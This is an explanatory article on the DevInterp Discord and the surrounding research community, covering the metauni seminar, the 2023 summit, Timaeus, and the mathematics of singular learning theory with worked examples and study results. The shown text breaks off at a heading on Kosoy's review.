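# The DevInterp Discord: seminars and reading groups on singular learning theory and developmental interpretability

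## What the DevInterp Discord is and the theory its members study

The DevInterp Discord is an online chat server for people who study how structure forms inside neural networks during training. DevInterp is short for developmental interpretability, a research programme that Hoogland (2023) presented in *Developmental Interpretability* as a new agenda for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Stan van Wingerden were the core team, according to their 2023 proposal on the funding site Manifund, and they were inviting people to the server by July 2023. Timaeus, a nonprofit that grew out of the same group, used the server as a main place to collaborate from October 2023, and was still asking readers to join "our Discord community" in February 2025. Members have used the server for a reading group,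 for discussing open problems and for supervising research. For example, MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors, told applicants on its *Developmental Interpretability* page that mentorship would run "remotely via the devinterp discord", and sent them to the server's #open-problems channel for project ideas. Timaeus's progress reports of February 2024 and February 2025 don't include membership figures.

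Several other servers are easy to confuse with the DevInterp Discord. Metauni, an online community of scholars founded in January 2021, has its own Discord and holds seminars inside the game platform Roblox. Murfet also founded metauni, and its learning seminar came before the DevInterp server, but the two communities are separate. The Mech Interp Discord is for projects in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network. Alignment Ecosystem Development's *In-person AI safety communities*, a 2026 directory, lists the Mech Interp Discord separately from an active Discord called "SLT & AI Safety". The directory's description of "SLT & AI Safety" mentions tools for detecting phase transitions in training and would fit the DevInterp Discord, though the directory does not connect the two names. Timaeus has also kept an internal Discord, where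 a later group of trainees and mentors exchanged messages, according to MATS's *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland* page.

### Why watch a network train

Developmental interpretability (devinterp) studies how a neural network changes during training by comparing copies saved along the way, whereas mechanistic interpretability usually starts from a finished network. The approach is modeled on developmental biology, where the order in which an embryo's parts appear helps explain the adult body.

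The programme's founders hoped that, if structure arrives in distinct stages, researchers could study what changed at each stage, which is a smaller problem than explaining the whole network at once. They also hoped that developers could use a measurement that detects a stage as it happens to decide when to look for a new capability, including one that their standard tests miss. Hoogland's stated aims also include preventing the sudden onset of dangerous capabilities. These goals depend on structure forming in detectable stages and on having something to measure. For the measurements, the programme turned to singular learning theory (SLT), a theory of Bayesian learning that the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same function.

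### Loss landscapes and singular models

A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, a long list of adjustable numbers. Each setting of the parameters has a loss, which measures the model's average error. The loss landscape is the surface formed by the loss over all possible settings. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, repeatedly estimates the local slope from a small batch of data and takes a small step downhill. SLT researchers usually study the landscape of the population loss, the average over every example the data source could produce, because the loss on a finite training set is only a noisy estimate of it.

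In an interview for episode *31* of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Murfet explained what is unusual about neural networks. Much of classical statistics assumes that different parameter settings give different models and that any tiny change in the parameters changes the model's predictions. When both assumptions hold, the population loss looks like a bowl near its minimum, and as data accumulate, the learner's beliefs settle around the bottom of the bowl in a Gaussian, or bell curve. Models that meet both assumptions are called regular, and all others are called singular.

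Simple examples show that neural networks break the classical theory's assumptions. Many networks use units that pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. Doubling the weights coming into such a unit and halving the weights going out leaves the network's function unchanged. The classical theory could handle this by counting all such settings as one, but the number of directions in which the parameters can move without changing the output also varies from place to place. For example, a model that multiplies its input x by two parameters, a and b, outputs abx. If the right answer is always zero, the loss is proportional to (ab)², so it is zero wherever a = 0 or b = 0. These perfect settings form a cross. On either arm, away from the centre, the parameters can move only along that arm without changing the output. At the centre they can move along either arm, but moving in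 both directions at once changes the output. The centre is a singularity, a point where the set of equally good settings is not a smooth line or surface.

This kind of freedom is called degeneracy. Murfet cares about it because different regions of the landscape, which correspond to different ways of solving the task, have different kinds and amounts of it. Other models have it too. Watanabe's page *singular learning theory* lists normal mixtures, Boltzmann machines and several other standard models as singular, along with neural networks.

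### The local learning coefficient

SLT measures degeneracy with the local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ. The LLC at a local minimum of the loss describes the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than a tolerance ε. As ε approaches zero, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε raised to the power λ, with an additional logarithmic factor at some singularities, such as the centre of the cross above. When λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly, so a comparatively large set of settings does nearly as well as the best one.

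Two losses with a single parameter w make the definition concrete:

- For the loss w², the settings within tolerance run from −√ε to √ε. Their total length is 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2.
- For the loss w⁴, they run from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4). Their total length is 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

With ε = 0.0001, the first interval has length 0.02 and the second 0.2. Both losses have one isolated minimum at w = 0, so neither has a free direction, along which the loss would stay exactly constant. The second loss is still more degenerate because it is flatter near the minimum. λ therefore depends on this flatness as well as on the number of free directions.

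In simple cases, λ can be found by counting. If the loss near a minimum is a sum of squares, λ is half the number of squares. In Murfet's example with ten parameters, a minimum that uses all ten squares has λ = 5, while one that uses only eight has λ = 4, and the two unused parameters can vary without changing the loss. A regular model with d parameters always has λ = d/2, so one can think of 2λ as an effective number of parameters, though it need not be a whole number.

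The LLC also measures complexity. Each time the tolerance halves, the volume of settings that meet it shrinks by a factor of 2^λ, so specifying one takes about λ more bits. A lower λ means a more degenerate, simpler model.

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large language model, so researchers estimate it. Timaeus's reading list, *Learn about SLT*, calls this the key experimental technique for applying the theory to real models, and credits the method to Edmund Lau and colleagues in 2023. Researchers run a random walk around the trained setting, with a pull towards low loss, and record how far the loss rises on average. If the walk visits each setting with probability proportional to e^(−t × loss), where t sets the strength of the pull, the average excess loss is 1/(2t) for w² and 1/(4t) for w⁴. Multiplying by t gives the two values of λ, 1/2 and 1/4. In a real network the result also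 depends on practical choices, such as how much noise to add and how tightly to hold the walk near its starting point, so an LLC in an experimental paper is an estimate with its own sources of error.

### Free energy and a worked example

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which spreads belief over all parameter settings, and reweights each setting by how probable it made the observed data. The result is the posterior. The learner's belief in a region of the landscape after n data points is the total posterior weight inside it. The region's free energy F is minus the logarithm of that total before normalisation, so the region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior weight.

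A rough argument shows where λ comes in. Let L be the lowest loss in the region, measured as the average negative log-probability per data point. The best setting there gets a weight of about e^(−nL). Settings whose loss exceeds L by much more than 1/n get far less, and contribute almost nothing. What remains is the volume of settings within a tolerance of 1/n, which by the definition of λ is roughly n^(−λ). Multiply the two factors, take minus the logarithm, and the result is

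F ≈ nL + λ log n.

Watanabe's formula for the free energy has one term that measures fit to the data and grows in proportion to n, the number of samples, and another that measures complexity and grows only with the logarithm of n. His proof uses advanced tools from algebraic geometry, which the metauni seminar set out to learn.

Suppose the landscape has two competing regions. Region A is simple and slightly inaccurate, with a loss of 0.11 and λ = 5. Region B is more accurate and more complex, with a loss of 0.10 and λ = 10. With natural logarithms, the formula gives:

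| Data points (n) | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Region with more belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 110 + 34.5 = 144.5 | 100 + 69.1 = 169.1 | A |
| 4,170 | 458.7 + 41.7 = 500.4 | 417.0 + 83.4 = 500.4 | Nearly equal |
| 10,000 | 1,100 + 46.1 = 1,146.1 | 1,000 + 92.1 = 1,092.1 | B |

The switch from A to B comes near n = 4,170, where B's advantage in fit, 0.01n, equals its penalty for complexity, 5 log n. Because free energy is a logarithm, modest differences in it correspond to enormous odds. At 1,000 data points, the posterior odds are tens of billions to one in favour of A. Near the crossing, A's posterior probability drops fairly fast, from about 99% at 3,640 data points to about 1% at 4,690.

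In a January 2026 abstract on Timaeus's website, Elliott and colleagues describe Bayesian learning in SLT as "an evolving tradeoff between accuracy and complexity". In the example, more data can move the learner from the simple region to the accurate one, but not back. If the two regions had equal loss, the one with lower λ would lead at every sample size where the formula applies, and its lead would grow as the sample size increased.

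The formula is an approximation for large n, and it leaves out smaller terms. If those terms counted against B by just 5 units, the switch would come about 560 data points later. Murfet went further on AXRP, saying that the theory alone cannot rule out that lower-order terms prevent such switches in real systems, even toy ones, so someone has to check whether they occur.

Free energy is also linked to generalisation, meaning how well a model predicts data it has not seen. One extra data point raises the free energy by about L + λ/n, which is also the expected loss on the next prediction. So at equal L, a more degenerate region predicts better from the same amount of data. Hoogland's 2025 talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* builds on this connection, and its summary presents degeneracy as the reason neural networks generalise. However, the region with the most posterior probability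 is not always the one that would predict best. In the example, B has the lower expected loss once n passes 500, but the posterior favours A until n reaches about 4,170, because free energy adds up the errors on all the data so far.

### Two kinds of phase transition

The switch from A to B is a Bayesian phase transition, meaning that the region of parameter space the posterior prefers changes as the number of data points grows. A dynamical phase transition is a rapid change in a network during training by gradient descent. People in the field often say "phase transition" for either, so a newcomer to the seminars has to work out each time which one the speaker means.

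The Bayesian and dynamical processes are different. In the Bayesian case, the learner weighs all settings at once, and its belief changes with the amount of data. Belief can shift from A to B even if only bad settings lie between them. In the dynamical case, SGD moves a single setting step by step over training time. It has to pass through whatever lies between A and B, so it may get stuck or never reach B.

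One might expect a connection because both processes depend on the same loss landscape. If the posterior moves through a series of increasingly complex solutions as data accumulate, perhaps a training run does something similar as it processes more examples. Murfet said on AXRP that this step has no rigorous justification. He said one might assume that the two learning processes are alike, make the prediction on that basis, and then test it.

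The free energy formula suggests testing an apparent transition by estimating the network's loss and LLC before and after it. If the loss has fallen and the LLC has risen, the two solutions behave like A and B, and a Bayesian learner should also switch between them at some number of data points. If the loss has fallen and the LLC has not risen, the later solution is at least as good on both counts, and the leading terms of the formula give no such switch. A sudden drop in the loss curve is not enough to distinguish these cases, because it carries no information about λ.

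Early results partly supported the idea. In February 2024 Timaeus reported previously hidden transitions in two small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. The larger had three million parameters. The transitions were consistent with phase transitions in the Bayesian sense but not necessarily fast when counted in SGD steps, so the group began to call them "developmental stages" instead. On AXRP, Murfet cited the same work and said it remained unclear whether the theory's predictions about phase transitions were relevant to very large models.

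## The metauni seminar and the first summit, 2022 to mid-2023

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, ran metauni's seminar on Watanabe's theory. Murfet lists algebraic geometry and deep learning among his research interests on his website, and the seminar combined the two. Metauni advertised it under the slogan "Singularities are knowledge" as a "learning seminar", in which participants work through an existing theory together.

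Participants met as avatars inside Roblox and talked over its voice chat. Speakers wrote on virtual whiteboards using *metaboard*, free software built by metauni's volunteers. The boards kept their contents between sessions, and anyone with a board's key could also read it in a web browser. Metauni opened its events to everyone and posted recordings on YouTube.

Metauni's home page doesn't give a start date, session count or attendance figures for the SLT seminar. The recordings share the series title *singular learning theory*, and seminar 20 has "late 2022" in its title. If the group met every week, the first session was around the middle of that year, or earlier if there were breaks. The numbering reaches at least 46, which fits the description in Timaeus's *Learn about SLT* of a weekly seminar with "dozens" of sessions on the subject. Most of the recordings last between one and two hours.

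### The syllabus

The titles follow a path from basic definitions to the main theorem, then on to neural networks and research questions.

| Seminar | Recorded title | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is learning? | Introduction |
| 2 | Fisher information, KL-divergence and singular models | How strongly predictions respond to small parameter changes, and how far they are from the truth |
| 4, 8 | From analytic to algebraic, parts I and III | Replacing a complicated loss function with polynomials |
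| 10 | Bounding the partition function | The total posterior weight before normalisation, whose logarithm gives the free energy |
| 12, 13 | Main theorem 1 and 2 | The central result of the theory |
| 16 | Minimal introduction to the geometry of tanh networks | Small networks built from a smooth, S-shaped function |
| 18 | The Kraft-McMillan theorem | How short the words of an unambiguous code can be |
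| 20 | State of scaling laws (late 2022) | How performance changes with model size and data |
| 21 | In-context learning | How a model uses examples in its prompt without changing its parameters |
| 22 | Open problems | Research questions |
| 23 | Newton diagrams in singular learning theory | A way to read λ off the exponents of many polynomials |

In-context learning came up again in seminars 31, 32 and 46. Seminar 33 began a series on solid state physics, and seminar 37 was the first on SLT and alignment.

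Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, who also ran metauni's reading group on AI safety, was a guest speaker several times. Seminar 14 was about the complexity of estimating a neural network's rank, which is the smallest number of hidden units that could compute the same function. Seminars 24 and 28 were about his October 2022 master's thesis, *Structural Degeneracy in Neural Networks*. Seminar 28 was part three and lasted more than two hours.

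The seminar's reading list, which the forum LessWrong reproduces on its *singular learning theory* topic page, starts with Watanabe's 2009 and 2018 textbooks. The other introductory references include four master's theses from 2021 and 2022, including one by Farrugia-Roberts and one on phase transitions in neural networks by Liam Carroll, whom Murfet supervised. Spencer Wong's thesis has the same main title as seminars 4 and 8, *From Analytic to Algebraic*.

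### The main theorem

The theorem gives the free energy formula for singular models. Deriving the formula requires working out how the integral of e^(−nK(w)) over all parameter settings w shrinks as the number of data points n grows, where K(w) is the loss at w minus the lowest possible loss.

In a regular model, statisticians use Laplace's approximation: they replace K near its minimum with a quadratic bowl, which turns the integral into a Gaussian one with a known answer. This fails for K = w₁²w₂², the cross-shaped example from earlier. All the second derivatives are zero at the centre, so the bowl is completely flat and the Gaussian integral is infinite. The general result, which *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) describes as a deep generalisation of Laplace's approximation, uses a different method:

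1. Change the coordinates. In 1964 Heisuke Hironaka proved a theorem on the resolution of singularities. It guarantees new coordinates u in which K is a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) × … × u_d^(2k_d), possibly times a factor that is never zero. Covering the whole neighbourhood of a singularity may take several sets of coordinates, called charts.
2. Keep track of volume. The change of coordinates stretches some places and squeezes others, which multiplies volumes by a factor that behaves like |u₁^h₁ × … × u_d^h_d|.
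3. Read off the exponents. For each coordinate that appears in K, compute (h + 1)/2k. The smallest value in any chart is λ. The largest number of coordinates that tie for this value in a single chart is the multiplicity, m.
4. Return to the integral. It shrinks in proportion to (log n)^(m−1)/n^λ. Taking minus the logarithm gives the complexity term λ log n and a smaller correction, −(m − 1) log log n.

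The ratio in step 3 can be derived from the case of a single coordinate. The integral of u^h e^(−nu^(2k)) gets nearly all its value from points where u is smaller than about n^(−1/2k), because the exponential is tiny beyond that. The integral of u^h up to that point is proportional to n^(−(h+1)/2k). With several coordinates, the contribution from the one with the smallest ratio shrinks most slowly as n grows, so it determines the total for large n.

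*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) credits Watanabe as the first to use the resolution of singularities to connect these geometric quantities to statistical learning. There are many ways to resolve the same singularity, but λ is the same for all of them, as *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) notes. The theorem requires K to be analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series.

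The example K = w₁²w₂² is already a product of even powers, so it needs no new coordinates. Both values of k are 1 and both values of h are 0. Each coordinate gives (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2, so λ = 1/2, and m = 2 because the two coordinates tie. A regular model with two parameters, such as K = w₁² + w₂², has λ = 1.

If both parameters range from −1 to 1 and the tolerance is 0.0001, the settings within tolerance cover an area of about 0.22 in the singular model and 0.0003 in the regular one. Making the tolerance a hundred times smaller shrinks the regular area a hundredfold, but the singular area only about sevenfold. With λ = 1/2 alone it would shrink tenfold, and the extra logarithm from m = 2 accounts for the difference. On the arms of the cross, away from the centre, K behaves like a single square, so λ is also 1/2 but m is 1. The centre is therefore more degenerate than the arms only because of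 its higher multiplicity.

The same calculation applies to a very small neural network. In slides on the website of the Topos Institute, a mathematics research institute, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel uses the network a·tanh(bx), which has one hidden unit, and notes that it is singular wherever ab = 0. If the correct output is always zero, K near the origin is a²b² times a positive factor, so λ is again 1/2, although the network has two parameters.

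Most cases need new coordinates. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) works through K = (x² + y²)z², where the obstacle is the sum x² + y². A blow-up removes it by replacing y with the slope t = y/x, so that K becomes x²(1 + t²)z². The factor 1 + t² is never zero, so it does not affect the exponents. The substitution also multiplies volumes by |x|, so h = 1 for x. The ratio is (1 + 1)/2 = 1 for x and (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2 for z. A second chart, which uses the slope x/y to cover the directions the first misses, gives the same numbers, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1. Without the volume factor, x would tie with z and the multiplicity would be wrong.

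Hironaka's theorem guarantees that suitable coordinates exist but does not directly provide them. People can find them by hand for models with a few parameters, but not for large networks, so researchers rely on sampling for those.

### From the seminar to the summit

The seminar's material reached AI safety researchers partly through Jesse Hoogland. In the explainer *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, Hoogland wrote of being "deeply indebted" to Carroll's thesis and to metauni's "wonderful seminars and notes". Hoogland and Murfet both spoke at a two-week summit on SLT and alignment in June 2023.

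The organisers' announcement, *Singularities against the Singularity*, describes a virtual week from 19 to 23 June and an in-person part in Berkeley, California, from 24 June to 2 July. The other speakers it names are Susan Wei, Shaowei Lin and Gietelink Oldenziel. Wei and Lin had already worked on the theory. Wei was first author on a 2022 paper with Murfet and others, *Deep learning is singular, and that's good*, and Lin had written a 2011 doctoral thesis on using algebra to evaluate integrals in Bayesian statistics.

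The organisers called the virtual week the Primer and designed it for people with the equivalent of a technical undergraduate degree. The planned lectures covered thermodynamics, catastrophe theory (the study of how smooth changes can cause sudden jumps), algebraic geometry and SLT itself. The week also included sessions on experiments, and introductions to AI alignment and mechanistic interpretability for the mathematicians. Lin (2023) wrote in *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* that the Topos Institute would live-stream the tutorials and that registration was free.

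For the second week, the organisers planned research talks, open discussions and a weekend hackathon to build tools based on SLT. As the main application, they chose the geometry behind *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues on small networks that store more features than they have dimensions. The announcement lists the Rose Garden Inn as the venue for this week. Lin's notice lists the inn in one passage and a house called Atlantis in another, and gives 1 July as the summit's last day.

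Watanabe gave a keynote of about half an hour. According to *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023), he explained that Bayesian phase transitions dominate learning in models such as neural networks. The organisers recorded more than 20 hours of lectures. The original YouTube link later stopped working, but the lectures were still available on another channel.

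### Carroll's posts

Carroll wrote a companion to the Primer, a series of LessWrong posts that begins with *DSLT 0 Distilling Singular Learning Theory*. The series grew out of Carroll's master's thesis, with Murfet as editor and a grant from the Long Term Future Fund. Readers need basic Bayesian statistics and multivariable calculus but no algebraic geometry. The posts explain the free energy formula through examples and animations, then use it to analyse phase transitions in two-layer networks small enough to understand completely. Carroll wrote that Watanabe had rigorously proved the core theorems, but that what they mean for modern deep learning and for alignment was "still speculative".

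Some readers doubted that the theory needed so much mathematics. One commenter argued that a simple count would do, because computers store parameters with limited precision. One can therefore count the settings that produce each function, and functions with more settings have an advantage. This explains why larger regions are favoured, but a count at one precision does not show how a region's size changes as the tolerance shrinks, which is what λ measures. Another commenter thought the comparison with classical theory was unfair, because some classical measures of complexity already depend on what a model can do rather than how many parameters it has, but agreed that those measures also fail to explain why neural networks generalise.

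### The agenda of July 2023

Carroll had planned to end the series with a post on alignment. Instead, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and Stan van Wingerden published a separate agenda, *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, on 12 July 2023 to mark the end of the summit.

Their working hypothesis was that enough of a network's structure forms in phase transitions for researchers to organise interpretability around these transitions. They also conjectured that most of what the deep learning literature calls phase transitions during training are transitions in the Bayesian sense. They had little evidence at this point. They had checked the details by hand in the toy models of superposition, and the summit lectures included preliminary results from that work.

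Hoogland and colleagues listed four ways the agenda could fail:

- Few important structures form in phase transitions, and the rest appear gradually.
- Transitions happen almost constantly, so there is no good way to pick out the ones that matter.
- Each transition involves most of the network, so researchers would have to interpret the whole network again every time.
- The structures form separately, and nobody can combine them into an account of the final model.

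They cited earlier findings against the third, which showed that networks can learn well even when training is restricted to a small number of directions. They planned to spend six months checking the first by collecting examples of transitions, finishing the analysis of the toy models and then studying induction heads, which are parts of a language model that continue patterns seen earlier in the text. After that, they expected to know whether the programme was viable and to start building more refined measurements.

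The discussion under the post was mostly about whether phase transitions deserved this central place. The alignment researcher John Wentworth thought the post understated their importance. Wentworth argued that when a network changes slowly, observers can extrapolate and have time to react, so sudden changes matter most for safety. In a later review, Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, called the agenda one of the most interesting in the field, but would have put generalisation at the centre. Kosoy also thought the theory lacked a link from ideal Bayesian learning to SGD and an account of what makes neural networks special among singular models. Wentworth's argument holds only if sudden changes in training are common and detectable, which the six months of checks were supposed to establish. Even if those checks succeeded, the link from Bayesian learning to SGD would still be missing.

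Mikhail Samin asked whether researchers could see a transition coming. Murfet replied that estimates of λ seemed to show a transition earlier than training and test performance did, for example in the toy models, but that it was unclear whether this was early enough to catch a structure as it starts to form.

The post directed newcomers to the summit recordings and Carroll's series, which the organisers of a follow-up conference in Oxford that November also recommended as preparation. It directed anyone who wanted to follow the research or join a project to the Discord. Hoogland fixed the invitation link after a reader reported that it had expired.

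## Timaeus and the growth of the Discord, late 2023 to 2024

Hoogland and his co-founders announced Timaeus on 22 October 2023, after about four months of planning. It began as a remote-first organisation whose members worked together "primarily through online seminars and the DevInterp Discord" and met in person at workshops and conferences. A commenter who kept a map of the AI safety field added the server to aisafety.com's list of communities.

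Timaeus's first funding was a $142,000 grant through Manifund, led by Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch. Hubinger, an alignment researcher who had supervised Hoogland at MATS, also became an adviser. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Timaeus said it could use another $500,000 and hoped to raise $1 million to $5 million in the second quarter of 2024 if the research went well. In February 2024 Timaeus had six people, paid them well below the usual rates in AI safety, and had enough money to last until October. A year later it had eight people and about $2.5 million for 2025.

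The forum version of the announcement describes the main focus as "research and research-training" and mentions a plan to pilot a course called "Mathematical Methods in AI Safety" at the University of Melbourne in late 2024. The February 2025 progress report doesn't mention the course. Neither progress report includes the schedule, topics or attendance of the online seminars. They cover outreach in more detail. By February 2024 the team had given talks at ten organisations, including DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

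### Events in person and online

The organisers held three in-person events in autumn 2023. The first was a four-day workshop in Amsterdam in September, run with collaborators at the city's university. At a hackathon in Melbourne in October, Nina Panickssery (then Nina Rimsky) and Dmitry Vaintrob estimated the learning coefficient of networks trained on modular addition, which wraps around as hours do on a clock. Hoogland said in a later AXRP episode that their estimates correlated very cleanly with the size of the task the network had to memorise (Filan, 2024, *38.2*).

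The third event was a conference at Wytham Abbey in Oxford from 5 to 12 November. Attendance, food and lodging were free, and all the places filled. The organisers then asked anyone who wanted to follow some of the talks online, or to visit for a day, to fill in a form and message them on Discord. They have not published how many people did. Academics came from Spain, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan. The conference was followed by a two-day programme for senior researchers on long-term open problems. Timaeus also planned virtual "demo days" that month, where independent and junior researchers could present their work.

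In 2024 the team turned to broader events. Hoogland told Filan about ILIAD, an August conference that combined SLT with other theoretical approaches to AI safety, and the first Australian AI Safety Forum, which Timaeus was helping to organise for November.

### Recordings and exercises for newcomers

The Devinterp YouTube channel has recorded conference lectures. *Learn about SLT* directs newcomers to lectures from two conferences and recommends *SLT High 1: The Logic of Phase Transitions* for learning to reason with the free energy formula.

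The written guides differ by the reader's background. For mathematicians and physicists, the reading list recommends Carroll's posts and then a set of pen-and-paper exercises by Zach Furman, a research assistant at Timaeus, warning that "reading is not enough". Timaeus' *Latest News* dates the exercises to August 2024. For programmers, the team released a Python package, also called devinterp, with notebooks that show how to estimate the LLC. Furman had explained the estimation in detail in a November 2023 post. Carroll and Edmund Lau wrote a shorter account of the toy model study discussed below, and Hoogland and others wrote one of the transformer study.

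### Polygons in a toy model

Chen, Lau, Wei and Murfet at the University of Melbourne, with Jake Mendel, had mostly or entirely finished the first of the two studies before Timaeus launched. They wanted to know whether the Bayesian phase transitions described by the theory occur in a real but tiny neural network, and whether SGD behaves similarly. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) used a network that compresses six numbers, only one of which is active at a time, into two and is trained to reconstruct all six. The network has 18 parameters: two for each input, which can be drawn as an arrow in the plane, and a bias (an added constant) for each output.

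Chen and colleagues proved that several regular polygons are critical points of the loss, where its slope is zero. In the pentagon solution, five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon and the network does not represent the sixth input. In the hexagon solution, it represents all six inputs.

| Solution | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

Here λ is half the number of parameters that affect the loss. Rotating all the arrows together never changes the loss, so 17 of the 18 parameters count at the hexagon, and λ = 17/2. At the pentagon, small changes to the unused arrow and its bias don't change the loss either. That removes three more parameters, so λ = 14/2. The hexagon is more accurate but more complex, so a Bayesian learner should start with the pentagon and switch to the hexagon once it has enough data.

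The free energy formula predicted the switch at about 600 data points. Chen and colleagues tested this by sampling from the posterior for ten datasets at each of a range of sizes, then sorting the samples by the number of corners their arrows formed. The posterior moved from the pentagon to the hexagon between 600 and 700 data points. This is good evidence that the formula can work at realistic sample sizes, because λ was known exactly and the prediction could have failed. The sorting was unreliable below 400 data points, and Chen and colleagues cautioned against reading much into those results.

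For SGD, Chen and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 data points. In one set of experiments, they started near a square to make transitions easier to see. In another, they started 400 runs from samples of the posterior at 100 data points. The loss tended to plateau near one of the known critical points and then drop to another, while the estimated λ rose. The estimates for the most degenerate solutions were sometimes negative, which is impossible for the true λ, but they found that the estimates were still in the correct order.

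From these results they proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis: whenever SGD moves from one solution to another, a Bayesian learner would also switch between the same two solutions at some number of data points. Their analysis supported this for all the SGD transitions they saw except two between variants of the square, where it was inconclusive. The converse is false, because they never saw SGD go from the pentagon to the hexagon, which was their best-tested switch and one they had confirmed in the posterior. SGD and the Bayesian learner did both trade simplicity for accuracy in the experiments.

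### Stages in two small transformers

The next step was to look for similar changes in models where nobody could list the solutions in advance. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained two such models for *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. One was a language model with about three million parameters and two layers of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression in context. Each prompt contained noisy examples of a new linear rule, and the model had to predict the next answer.

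They estimated the LLC at many points during training and placed a boundary between stages wherever its curve briefly levelled off. Then they looked within each stage for changes in what the model did and how it worked. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word.

| Model | Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Learns common sequences of three and four tokens, and starts to use position |
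| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Forms heads that look at the previous token; the LLC falls |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads and starts to learn in context |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Ignores the examples and predicts zero, the best guess without them |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | Improves on typical inputs but gets worse on unusually large ones; the LLC falls |

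Each model also had a fifth and final stage, in which Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change. Training runs with different random seeds divided into similar stages. In the regression model, standard measures of the loss landscape's curvature did not show the clear boundaries that the LLC did.

The late regression stages are the most relevant to safety. Someone watching only the average loss would have seen steady improvement while the model became less reliable on unusual inputs. The LLC showed a change in these stages without anyone having to know what to look for, although people still had to work out what had changed.

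The evidence has limits. Hoogland and colleagues drew the stage boundaries first and then looked for changes to match, and with enough measurements one could probably find a change in most stretches of training. They called the link between degeneracy and development preliminary, had not shown that one causes the other, and did not claim that other transformers go through the same stages. The estimator also assumes that the network is at a local minimum of the loss, which is usually not true in the middle of training. They got stable estimates by keeping the random walk close to its starting point.

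The LLC fell in three of the ten stages, which is a further problem for the theory because in the standard Bayesian transition, as in the toy model, loss goes down and λ goes up. For the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues suggested that part of the drop came from weights in the normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network. Many of these weights went to zero, so the output stopped depending on many other parameters. A lower λ at the same loss reduces free energy, but they left a full explanation as an open problem.

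In February 2024, Timaeus was now fairly confident that enough important structure would form in discrete stages for devinterp to be viable. For two very small models, this answers part of the first worry in the 2023 agenda, that most structure appears gradually.

In October 2024 Wang and colleagues followed up with the refined LLC, a more precise measurement that covers only some of the weights or uses a different dataset. Hoogland told Filan that in the same kind of two-layer language model, the induction heads became more complex and separated from each other when measured on computer code, and that one specialised in syntax and punctuation. The team also found a circuit that helps the model close nested brackets and quotation marks in the right order, but they still had to switch off individual heads to confirm that the two layers worked together.

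By February 2025, Timaeus had run its estimation methods on models with billions of parameters, often using only a few hundred samples per estimate. That removed a practical obstacle, but being able to estimate a large model's LLC does not by itself show that the model develops in stages.

### Are they really phase transitions?

In the October 2023 announcement, Timaeus said the strongest criticism it knew was that researchers had established that phase transitions exist in neural network training, but not how common they are or whether they make a good target for alignment. One commenter questioned whether even their existence had been established. Many larger networks have S-shaped loss curves, with a plateau, a rapid drop and another plateau, but the commenter knew of no clear case outside toy models of a phase transition in the physicist's sense, where the minimum of some energy changes.

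The commenter thought a simpler effect probably explained the curves, and cited a post called *Multi-Component Learning and S-Curves*. When two parts of a network are useful only together, each learns slowly until the other has developed. Suppose the correct output for the earlier model, which outputs abx, is x, so that the loss is (1 − ab)². The slope for a is proportional to b, and the slope for b is proportional to a. If both start at 0.01 and follow the slope downhill in very small steps, the loss follows an S-shaped curve even though the loss landscape doesn't change. The loss takes about 60% of the time to fall from 1 to 0.81, and the other 40% to fall from 0.81 to 0.01.

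Murfet replied that people were using one name for two kinds of transition. An S-shaped curve can indicate a dynamical transition, while a Bayesian transition is a phase transition in the physicist's sense. He agreed that the link between them was not obvious, but thought SLT provided one, because critical points of the loss also determine the phases of Bayesian learning. He argued that, with enough data, the only real way a drop in the loss could lack a Bayesian transition behind it is if λ failed to rise, which researchers can check by estimating λ. The toy model had passed this test, and he thought the hackathon project on modular addition also provided evidence. He accepted that nobody had shown that Bayesian transitions occur in non-toy networks, but was reasonably confident that they do.

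The commenter's basic point still holds after this reply, since the shape of the loss curve alone cannot show whether a stage is a Bayesian transition. Murfet contributed a test that a stage can fail, and some stages in the transformer study soon did. Those stages may still be important changes in the network, but the argument from rising λ doesn't show that they are Bayesian transitions.

Another commenter worried that a detector of transitions would be "firing all the time". The team replied that it was too early to know how many transitions a large language model goes through, but that they probably come in many sizes, from a single feature entering superposition to the start of in-context learning, and that the large ones should be easier to find. The team also said the agenda could turn out to be useless for alignment if there were a few large transitions that anyone can see, while everything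 that matters for safety happened in much smaller ones that aren't practical to detect.

### Kosoy's review

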